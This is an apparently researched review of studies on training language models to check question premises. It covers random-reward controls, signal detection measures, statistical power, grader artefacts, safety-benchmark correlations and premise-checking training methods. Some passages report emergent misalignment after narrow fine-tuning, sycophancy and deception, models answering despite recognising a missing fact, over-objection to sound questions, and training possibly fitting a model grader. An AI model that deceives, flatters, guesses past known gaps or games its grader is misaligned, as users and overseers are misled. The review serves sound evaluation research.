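| Capability tests without faulty questions | Both tests counted the same behaviour |
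| Alignment tests that include sound questions | The model simply objects to everything more often |
| Several training runs per group | One run was lucky |
| More than one model family | The result depends on one model's pretraining |

Published studies have used parts of this design. OpenAI's work on beneficial traits compared models trained on the same data with different rewards. Agentic Critical Training, a method for teaching models to judge actions, was tested against controls that used the same pairs of actions. These controls don't separate gaining new ability from eliciting existing ability. That requires other evidence, such as a pass@k test, which gives each model many attempts at a question.

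### Random rewards can raise scores

A sham group is useful because random rewards can produce large gains, even though they carry no information about which replies are good. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that specialises in mathematics. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points. Rewarding each answer with 50% probability, regardless of its content, raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

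A team that had tested a conduct reward only on this model and seen a 20-point rise could easily have attributed the rise to the model's new habit of questioning. The same random rewards left Llama and OLMo models about the same or made them worse, which is why the ideal experiment uses more than one model family.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of its replies included Python code, although it had no way to run the code. Those replies were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of replies with code to about 95%. Making every reply begin with "Let's solve this using Python" improved the untrained model's score by 15 points, so a large part of the gain came from elicitation.

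Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards favour existing habits because of clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far each update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% of the token's starting probability. Once the probability has risen by more than that, further rewards have no effect, but penalties still do. A token that starts at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while one that starts at 90% can never reach it, because its probability would have to rise to 108%. This biases training towards what the model already does often, even if rewards and penalties are equally common. When the researchers removed clipping, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

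Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It completed none of the problems from a benchmark released after the model. The researchers then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They concluded that random rewards had mostly helped the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorisation.

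Wu and colleagues also found that the Qwen base models scored much lower when the prompt used the official chat format than when it did not. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the models back to the score they could already reach without that format. In an essay on similar cases, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a reinforcement learning method should at least beat improvements that need no training, such as adding worked examples to the prompt. In the four-group experiment, this means finding a good prompt for the untrained model before measuring any group's gain.

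Researchers still dispute the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects both accounts, arguing that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen's. It attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, since a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checks, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

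Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, add evidence that contamination does not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Using saved copies of OLMo-2, they found such gains on newly generated problems. In one experiment, they trained two copies on the same answers with the same random rewards. One copy came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding higher-quality and more task-focused data. When the later copy produced the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. Because the answers and rewards were identical, the difference in gains must come from the models.

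A model's current score also doesn't show how much it will gain from training. Mao and colleagues found two copies that both scored 3.5% on the new problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. All four groups and the sham should therefore start from the same copy of the model, not just from models with equal scores.

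### Better judgement or more suspicion

Random rewards complicate the capability results. The alignment results are also hard to interpret, because a test made only of faulty questions can't show whether a model has become better at noticing faults or more suspicious of questions in general.

A model can object to more faulty questions after training without getting any better at telling them apart from sound ones. Suppose it objects to 50% of faulty questions before training and 80% afterwards, but its objections to sound questions also rise, from 10% to 33%. A test with only faulty questions would make this look like a big improvement.

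Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, makes this precise. It assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and that the model objects when the evidence passes a threshold. For both sound and faulty questions, the amount of evidence follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for sound questions and $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime") for faulty ones. The larger $d'$ is, the less the two distributions overlap and the better the model can tell faulty questions from sound ones.

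Let $H$ be the share of faulty questions the model objects to and $F$ the share of sound ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Half the curve lies below its average, so $z(0.50) = 0$, while $z(0.10) = -1.28$. Before training, $d' = 0 - (-1.28) = 1.28$. Afterwards, $z(0.80) = 0.84$ and $z(0.33) = -0.44$, so $d' = 0.84 + 0.44 = 1.28$ again. Only the threshold has moved, from 1.28 to 0.44. If detection had risen to 80% while false alarms stayed at 10%, $d'$ would have been 2.12, a real gain in discrimination.

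Whether the lower threshold is useful depends on how common faulty questions are. In a test where half the questions are faulty, the model's share of correct judgements rises from 70% to 73.5%, even though it is no better at telling faulty questions from sound ones. If only one question in ten is faulty, which seems closer to ordinary use, the share falls from 86% to about 68%. In 1,000 questions with that mix, the model would wrongly object to 297 sound ones, up from 90.

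Existing safety tests have the same weakness. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model labels records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. If a proportion $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

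$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}.$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, which gives a score of 0.690. This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. o3-mini, which was best at recognising safe records, scored only 0.702.

Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct labels for safe and unsafe records. A model that gives every record the same label scores 0.5, as it should. But a change of threshold can still raise balanced accuracy, as in the example above, where it rose from 70% to 73.5%. The safest course is to report $H$ and $F$ along with $d'$. If the evidence doesn't follow normal curves of equal width, $d'$ can also change with the threshold, and researchers would do better to ask the model for a confidence rating and compare groups across many thresholds.

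### How many questions and how many runs

Most claims about capability in this field involve gains of a few points, and small tests can't measure them reliably. Suppose two groups score about 75% and the researchers want to detect a difference of 3 points. They accept a 5% chance of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of independent attempts each group needs is

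$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the typical score, $\delta$ is the difference, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the $z$ values for the chosen error rate and power. With $p = 0.75$ and $\delta = 0.03$, the required sample is $0.375 \times 7.84 / 0.0009$, or about 3,300 attempts per group. With the 500 questions of MATH-500, the researchers could detect differences no smaller than about 7.7 points with the same power.

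Giving both groups the same questions and comparing them question by question helps with this. If exactly one of the two models gets the right answer on 15% of the questions, about 1,300 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference. Asking each question several times doesn't solve the problem, because a model that fails a question once will probably fail it again.

The four-group design needs fewer attempts for some comparisons and more for others. The average effect of the conduct reward draws on all four groups, so it needs half as many attempts per group as a comparison of two groups, about 1,600. The interaction is a difference between two differences and needs twice as many, about 6,500. A study large enough to detect the reward's average effect may therefore be far too small to detect that the effect is larger with faulty problems.

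These calculations all measure the uncertainty that comes from testing a finished model on one set of questions instead of another. They don't measure how much the result could change if the same model were trained again. Mao and colleagues repeated one of their random-reward experiments 16 times. The model started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 points on average, but the best run reached 80%. A team that had done only that run could have tested the model on a million questions, reported a tiny margin of error and still been badly wrong about the method.

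Random rewards probably make training unusually erratic, but ordinary variation between runs also matters. If final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, each group needs about seven runs to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power, even with unlimited test questions. With one run per group, the score difference between two identical methods would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

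### Answer format and reasoning style

Training can also change how a model formats its answers, which an automatic grader may mistake for a change in ability. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), a model correctly answered a science question with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s". After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it gave the same answer inside a LaTeX box. A grading program that accepted only boxed answers marked the first response wrong and the second right.

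Lyu measured the effect in four pairs of released 7-billion-parameter models, before and after such training, by marking their answers to multiple-choice questions outside mathematics in two ways. The average gain was 22.5 points when the answers were marked with programs from public evaluation code. It was 4.0 points when the same text was marked with a program that recognised a stated answer in either form, so 82% of the reported gain came from format. Using separate language models to read the replies gave a figure of 77%.

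The effect was almost absent in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with another method, so it doesn't discredit every reported case of transfer. But these gains were the kind of evidence that supporters of transfer look for, since the questions came from subjects outside the training data. Epistemic training seems especially likely to cause this problem, because it encourages replies such as "540 metres, assuming that he completes every session". The same marker should grade all groups, and it should be able to find an answer in a qualified sentence.

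Supervised fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ability to reason at length when another model writes the example replies. In experiments published in May 2026, researchers fine-tuned models on other models' replies to everyday chat requests. The trained models mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on a multiple-choice test that required no written reasoning, but some did much worse on MATH-500 and on Olympiad problems, where they had to reason at length. This happened even when a stronger model had written the replies, so copying a weaker model doesn't fully explain the drop.

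The researchers tentatively attributed the drop in performance to the models adopting an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they weren't good at using. The best evidence is that most of the lost performance came back with a small amount of training on chat replies the model had written before the fine-tuning, even though those replies had nothing to do with the tests. Starting a solution with some of the original model's text also helped. By contrast, training on another model's lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm, even though the numbers were harder for the model to predict than ordinary replies.

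This could mislead a study of epistemic training in either direction. If a stronger model writes replies that check premises, the student trained on them may score lower in mathematics because of the stronger model's style, and the researchers may report an alignment tax. If they then train the student on its own replies, the recovery may look like a capability gain. A fair comparison group would train on replies that the same stronger model wrote without checking premises. The researchers could then give every group the same brief training on its own earlier replies before the tests. Reinforcement learning mostly avoids the problem, since the model learns from its own answers.

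### What correlations across models can show

Researchers often lack the resources for controlled training, so they compare existing models. If more capable models also get better safety scores, researchers may be too quick to conclude that capability and safety go together.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), the most influential comparison of this kind, Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. They collected dozens of models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that varied most across models. Among chat models, this single combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used each model's score on it as its capability score.

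They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
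| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. About half the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, so a developer could raise those scores just by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. But more capable models did worse on sycophancy, agreeing with users more.

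Whether a model appears well calibrated can depend on the measure used. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But if the score counts only whether each answer was right, the first model scores $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and the second scores $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier scores and accuracy across chat models. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy directly, was only 0.20. A study of epistemic training should report calibration error so that a rise in accuracy isn't mistaken for a rise in honesty.

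The July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and safety differed widely across benchmarks. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules), and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the set to about 40 models, the last two correlations became 0.34 and −0.16, though the uncertainty was large enough that the change might be due to chance.

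Even within R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU scores depended on the measure. It was 0.71 for balanced accuracy but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe. The second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models the researchers tested. Similarly, across seven models, recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed to conflict with refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

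The audit therefore supports the warning in *Safetywashing* that researchers must measure how a safety benchmark relates to capability, but it gives little reason to expect a single, stable result. In the audit, Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, and their capability measure leaves out planning and tool use. After adjusting for capability, they found no link between the safety scores and task success, but with about 20 models they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

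A larger set of models would give more precise correlations but still wouldn't show what a particular kind of training causes. Suppose three models, small, medium and large, score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 50, 65 and 80 in honesty before honesty training. The training raises each model's honesty score by 5 points and lowers its mathematics score by 2. Across all six sets of scores, before and after training, the rank correlation between mathematics and honesty is 0.83, even though the training lowered every model's mathematics score. The correlation mostly reflects size, which improves both scores.

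Real models also differ in their data, release dates and developers, and a company with the resources to train a strong model may spend more on safety too. In the audit, models with similar capability scores had quite different safety scores depending on who made them. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero. To learn what an intervention does, researchers have to apply it to one copy of a model, withhold it from another and compare the two.

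### A benchmark with matched controls

The clearest recent example of such a comparison is a study of training that makes models worse, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). It introduced a benchmark called EMERGE to measure emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to behave badly on unrelated requests. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the problem and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination.

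For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts with the same settings, but with good replies instead of bad ones. If a model trained on false medical advice becomes deceptive and its control does not, neither the medical subject matter nor the extra training can be the cause. They also removed test questions that shared a subject with the training data, so that a model giving more bad medical advice would not count as evidence of a broader change.

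Models differ in how often they misbehave to begin with, so the benchmark measures each change as a share of the room left for it. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A rise from 60% to 80% is a shift of 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining 40 points. The average shift was 0.233 for the models trained on bad replies and −0.023 for their controls. The gap was largest for deception, where the shifts were 0.429 and −0.114.

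Ministral-3-14B had a shift of 0.275 after training on the secure-code control data, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code data was the only control data that did not reuse the original prompts, so some of the damage attributed to insecure code in that model may have come from training on code in general. A control can be much less useful when its data only roughly matches the data it is compared with.

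EMERGE measures capability separately, with tests of science questions, school mathematics and following instructions. This matters because a model that has forgotten a fact can appear to be lying about it. Domingues and colleagues flag any model that loses more than 5 points while its misalignment rises. Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest misalignment shift, lost 6.7 points on average, so part of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability. But across all the models, those trained on bad replies lost only 1.4 points on average and the controls gained 0.1, a difference too small to explain the main result.

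The capability check can miss small changes in a single model. It uses 500 science questions and 200 for each of the other tests, so near 75% accuracy it could reliably detect only changes of about 6 points or more in one fine-tuned model, unless the analysis compared results question by question. The researchers also trained each model only once on each dataset, and their error bars leave out variation between runs. This matters less for an average over about a hundred pairs than for any one pair.

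The same design would suit supervised epistemic training with little change. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same mixture of faulty and sound questions, with replies by the same writer. The writer would check the premises in the replies for one copy and answer in the usual way for the other. To detect a gain of 3 points in mathematics, the researchers would need a much larger capability test than EMERGE's and several runs of each copy.

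## Training models to check the premises of a question

The most direct way to teach a model to question its inputs is to train it on problems with missing information and reward it for detecting the gap. Researchers tried this because reasoning models in early 2025 often detected that a number was missing but answered anyway, as Fan and colleagues found.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Fan and colleagues compared models that differed in many ways, so their results couldn't show that reasoning training caused the failure. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on.

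The benchmark combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones. Some questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer, and others leave out a necessary detail. In one, a dog's owner states the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on reasoning tasks but generally reduced abstention further. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable without saying so. If that is right, training mostly has to elicit an ability that the models already have.

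Models don't seem to learn to abstain just by becoming more capable. Kirichenko and colleagues found that size had almost no effect on abstention among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. They also tested Tulu 3 after each stage of its post-training. Post-training as a whole increased abstention on most kinds of question, though not on questions with missing context, but the stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced it. One would expect this reduction when a model can earn the reward with a lucky guess but not by objecting honestly to the question.

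Other alignment training can have a similar effect. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with no correct option. Models with alignment training often chose a wrong option anyway, while base models, especially larger ones, were better at refusing. These results may differ from the Tulu 3 results because the models were told to pick an option, and alignment training teaches models to follow instructions.

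Somewhat newer models had the same weakness. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen3-8B asked for a missing number in 76% of faulty problems when it answered directly, but in only 58% when it reasoned at length first. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 on questions with several missing details. Each model got all the missing details before answering in only about 12% of conversations. These models date from 2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since, so the figures may be out of date for them.

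### Adding unanswerable problems to ordinary training

If the reward causes the problem, the simplest remedy is to change some of the training problems so that admitting ignorance earns a reward. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested this with four small models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They first measured the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from saying it didn't know on 30% of unanswerable word problems to saying so on 8%, a drop they call the hallucination tax.

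They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini created these by altering answerable problems, for example by deleting a key fact, making a key fact vague or adding an impossible condition. They instructed the model in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A response scored 1 if it correctly answered an answerable problem or said "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

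| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable word problems, ordinary training | Same, with 10% unanswerable | "I don't know" on unanswerable factual questions, ordinary training | Same, with 10% unanswerable | Average change in accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | −2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | −2.2 points |
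| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | −2.0 points |

For three of the models, adding a small share of unanswerable problems to the training data more than reversed the damage. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 30% and ended at 85%. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training data.

The training reduced accuracy slightly but fairly consistently. Across four models and five tests, accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons, stayed the same in five and rose in one. The biggest drops were on a test with only 40 questions, and without that test the average loss was 1.6 points. Accuracy fell further when unanswerable problems made up a larger share of the training data. When they made up half, Llama's average accuracy was 25%, compared with 36% under ordinary training.

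This comparison comes closest of any in these studies to a fair test of whether premise checking improves mathematical ability, because both versions of each model had the same training apart from the replaced problems. The version that learned to spot missing information scored slightly lower on sound problems, though it should have scored higher if that skill made a model reason more carefully in general. The comparison isn't perfect, since that version also practised on 10% fewer solvable problems and may have lost marks by saying "I don't know" to problems it could have solved.

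All 1,032 questions in the factual test were unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. Song and colleagues take the results as evidence that purely mathematical training taught the models to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. But the training never rewarded a correct factual answer, so the models may have just become reluctant to answer questions outside mathematics. Testing them on ordinary factual questions too would have shown which explanation is right.

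### Asking for the missing information

When a model says "I don't know", the user is left to work out what went wrong. Wang and colleagues wanted models to ask for the missing fact and then solve the problem. They built two test sets from GSM8K by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 mark the key facts in each problem, remove one at random and smooth the wording.

A model can detect that something is wrong with a question and still ask for clarification that doesn't help. In one example, Axel has 50 silver pesos, Anna has twice as many silver pesos as Axel and 40 more gold pesos, and the question is how many pesos they have together. The question leaves out how many gold pesos Axel has. With that number included, the answer is 350. Before training, Qwen3-8B asked whether gold and silver pesos were worth the same, and then answered 150. After training, it identified Axel's number of gold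 pesos as the missing information.

The researchers filtered the problems by having DeepSeek-V3 attempt each one 16 times. They discarded a problem if in more than 12 attempts the model answered without asking a question, since the problem was probably still solvable. They also discarded it if in more than 12 attempts the model asked and then succeeded, since it was too easy, or if every attempt failed. This left 1,368 problems in GSM-MC. A harder set of 1,134 problems, GSM-MCE, also contains irrelevant details meant to distract the model.

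During a test, the prompt tells the model to answer if it can and otherwise to ask for what it needs. A second language model, which has the full problem, plays the user and supplies the missing fact if the model asks for it.

The model first learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to reproduce successful conversations that Qwen3-8B had generated, along with solutions to sound problems. It was then trained using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Asking a question added 0.5 if the problem was faulty and subtracted 0.5 if it was sound. The faulty training problems came from GSM8K's training set, mixed with the original versions.

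The main result is that training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning at length, from 0.15% to 74% on GSM-MC. The gain shows that the model learned to ask usable questions, which is valuable, but it does not show that the model became better at mathematics. The score counts the answer the model gives after the user has supplied a missing number. Before training, the model asked for the number in fewer than 1% of cases, so it almost never received it. After training, it asked in 97% of cases, and with the number supplied it faced roughly an ordinary school problem, a kind it could already solve 88% of the time.

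The scores on ordinary GSM8K problems, where nothing is missing, are better evidence about capability.

| Model | Before training | Supervised stage only | Reinforcement learning only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, answering directly | 78.0% | 78.3% | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning at length | 87.8% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 92.2% | 91.7% | 90.6% | 91.2% |
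| Qwen3-8B, reasoning at length | 94.6% | 95.6% | 92.3% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.1% | 48.6% | 79.2% | 75.7% |

GSM8K scores rose by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 11.7 for Llama, which is more than the "slight improvements" Wang and colleagues describe in the smaller models. The test set has about 1,320 questions, so two equally good models scoring near 80% should rarely differ by more than 3 points because of which questions it includes. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from the choice of questions, but ruling out a lucky training run would require repeating the training.

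It is much less clear that premise checking caused the higher GSM8K scores. The models also practised on sound GSM8K problems and earned rewards for solving them, which would probably raise their scores anyway. The researchers did not train a control model on the sound problems alone, and they tested capability only on questions from the same source as the training problems.

The pattern of gains also suggests that training drew out an ability the model already had. Qwen3-1.7B improved only when it answered directly, and even then it ended below the 87.8% it could already reach by reasoning at length. Its direct answers grew longer during reinforcement learning, so it may just have started to do some of that reasoning unprompted.

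An experiment meant to test the data filtering gives another reason to doubt that asking for missing numbers and solving problems share a cause. When Qwen3-1.7B went through the supervised stage with unfiltered problems, it became much worse at asking, scoring 27% on GSM-MC instead of 44%. But it was better at solving ordinary problems, scoring 90.8% on GSM8K with the same long reasoning, compared with 86.1% for the version trained on filtered problems.

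The questioning skill itself did transfer to harder mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B with long reasoning from 17% to 60% on problems that Fan and colleagues had adapted from competition mathematics. Judging by the percentages, the set had only 52 problems, but a gain of that size is still convincing. As before, the gain includes the benefit of receiving the missing fact.

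### Does premise checking make a model more careful?

*Pause or Fabricate* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues more directly for a shared cause. It suggests that a model that must decide whether it has enough information learns to examine a problem's structure more thoroughly, and that this helps even when nothing is missing.

Their method uses conversations of up to four turns. Half the training problems are complete, and the other half lack a sentence containing a number. If the model tries to solve an incomplete problem, it learns only that its answer is wrong. If it reports that information is missing, it receives the missing sentence and can continue. With the basic rewards set to 1, a model that reports the gap after $n$ failed attempts and then solves the problem earns

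$$0.3 \times 0.5^n + 0.7.$$

This is 1 if the model reports the gap immediately and 0.85 if it first makes one failed attempt. On complete problems, a correct answer earns 1 and a needless request loses 2.

After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct detected 90.8% of the gaps in altered GSM8K problems, up from 4.6%, and solved 61.6% of the problems, up from 1.8%. It also wrote about 40% less, because it stopped reasoning from numbers it had made up. Prompting alone raised detection to 45.7%, and supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data raised it to 64.6%.

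Scores on complete problems rose as well.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 52.0% | 69.7% | 26.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 77.1% | 83.7% | 43.7% | 46.2% |

The paper's introduction reports a gain of up to 7% on GSM8K, which fits only the larger model's result. Of the four gains, only the 2.5-point gain on MATH-500 is small enough that it could be noise from the choice of test questions.

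The models got these scores without help, since a complete problem has no missing information to ask for. But Qiu and colleagues compare the trained models only with the untrained ones. Half the training consisted of solving complete problems for a reward, and they didn't train a model on complete problems alone. Song and colleagues did run that kind of comparison, and the models trained partly on unanswerable problems did slightly worse. Training a model to ask for missing information in conversation might have a benefit that training it to say "I don't know" lacks, but for now practice on complete problems is the simpler explanation for the scores.

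Some of the gain may also come from learning the format. The prompt required the model to put its working in one section and only the final answer in another, and a model that learns to use the first section gets a chance to think before it answers. In a published example, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model left the first section empty and wrote its working in the second. The problem was to divide a certain whole number by 3 and by 5 and add the two remainders, but it didn't give enough information to identify the number. The model tried to add up every possible remainder, got the addition wrong and answered 15.

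One experiment partly separates noticing that information is missing from using that information once it is supplied. Models received feedback whether or not they had noticed the gap, and the researchers counted how often the models then solved the problem. Among altered GSM8K problems where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had missed the gap, its success rate rose from 36.9% before training to 48.2% after. This suggests that the model got better at using new information as well as asking for it. But the trained model missed fewer gaps, so the two percentages cover different problems, and practice at solving problems could explain this improvement too.

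The two goals can also conflict. When the researchers removed the penalty for reporting a gap late, detection fell from 93.6% to 89.4%, but the share of problems solved rose from 61.7% to 65.9%. They suggest that the pressure to object early may lead the model to give up too soon on hard problems.

The method also helped on altered questions about general knowledge and common sense. On the common-sense questions, success rates for the smaller models rose by more than 18 points. These gains are evidence that premise checking transfers beyond mathematics, but not that other abilities do, because the models again received the missing facts when they asked, and the researchers didn't report scores on the unaltered questions.

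### Questions with several gaps or false claims

Zhao and colleagues extended this kind of training to medicine, science and general reasoning. Their benchmark, AskBench, has 400 questions with details removed and 400 with confident false claims added. For example, a user might assert that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion, which it doesn't, and ask a question based on that claim. Each question has a checklist of details the model should ask for or claims it should correct.

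Researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on missing details and one on false claims. A larger language model read each reply and set the reward. The model being trained lost 2 points for answering before the last turn and 0.8 for asking about nothing on a checklist. It gained 0.8 for a question that covered part of the checklist and 1 for a question that covered all of it. On the last turn, it gained 1 for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one.

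The version trained on questions with missing details answered 62% of such questions correctly, up from 33%, and obtained every item on the checklist in 68% of conversations, up from 21%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 57% accuracy but completed the checklist in only 12% of conversations. This suggests that many of the removed details weren't essential, or that a strong model could guess them.

The researchers also tested both versions on the original, complete questions, with nobody to ask. If sound, these results would be the best evidence in this area that training a model to question its inputs improves its unaided reasoning.

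| Test | Before training | Trained on missing details | Trained on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.0% | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 65.3% | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 30.9% | 49.7% | 78.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 50.6% | 75.8% | 76.0% |

The benchmark scores are hard to believe. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on false claims beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3% on MedQA and GPT-4.1's 70.1% on GPQA-Diamond. Yet when GPQA questions contained false claims, the same model answered only 32% correctly, even though it had corrected every false claim in 78% of the conversations that reached an answer. A model that really knew the answers to 78% of the original questions should have done much better.

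The language model that set the rewards also graded the tests, so training may have taught the models to write answers that this grader accepts. Scores hardly improved on MATH-500, where the grader checked whether each answer was mathematically equivalent to the correct one. When the researchers compared several graders, they agreed on whether an answer was correct in at least 96% of cases, but the comparison covered 50 conversations about missing details, not the scores in the table. The gains on multiple-choice tests should carry little weight until someone regrades those answers with a simple program that reads the chosen option.

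### Asking a teacher for help

The problems in *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025) are complete. A 7-billion-parameter student model asks a 72-billion-parameter teacher up to five questions, and the teacher may give hints but not the answer. The researchers chose mathematics and coding problems that the teacher could solve and the student usually couldn't.

At each turn, the student or a stronger model proposed several questions. Each was scored by how often the student solved the problem after the question was put to the teacher. The student was then trained to reproduce the most useful question and to prefer it to the others.

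The score was the chance that at least one of five attempts was correct. In mathematics, an untrained Qwen student's score rose from 10% before any questions to 96% after five, and almost all of that gain came from the conversation. With training, the student learned faster but reached about the same final score. When both also received feedback on a first attempt, the trained student scored 71% after one question and the untrained student 51%, but both scored about 96% after five.

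The paper's largest reported gain from training, 54.7 points, seems to include the effect of feedback. It matches the difference between a trained Mistral student that had received feedback on a first attempt and an untrained one that had not. When both students had received feedback, the gain was 30.7 points.

The student may not have learned much mathematics even from the conversation, since the gains were nearly as large when the student and the teacher were the same 7-billion-parameter model. When the researchers scored the student, it had to give only a final answer, so the conversation may have taken the place of written reasoning. Ambati and colleagues offer much the same explanation. In coding, the teacher's knowledge did matter, and teachers with 7 or 14 billion parameters made the student worse.

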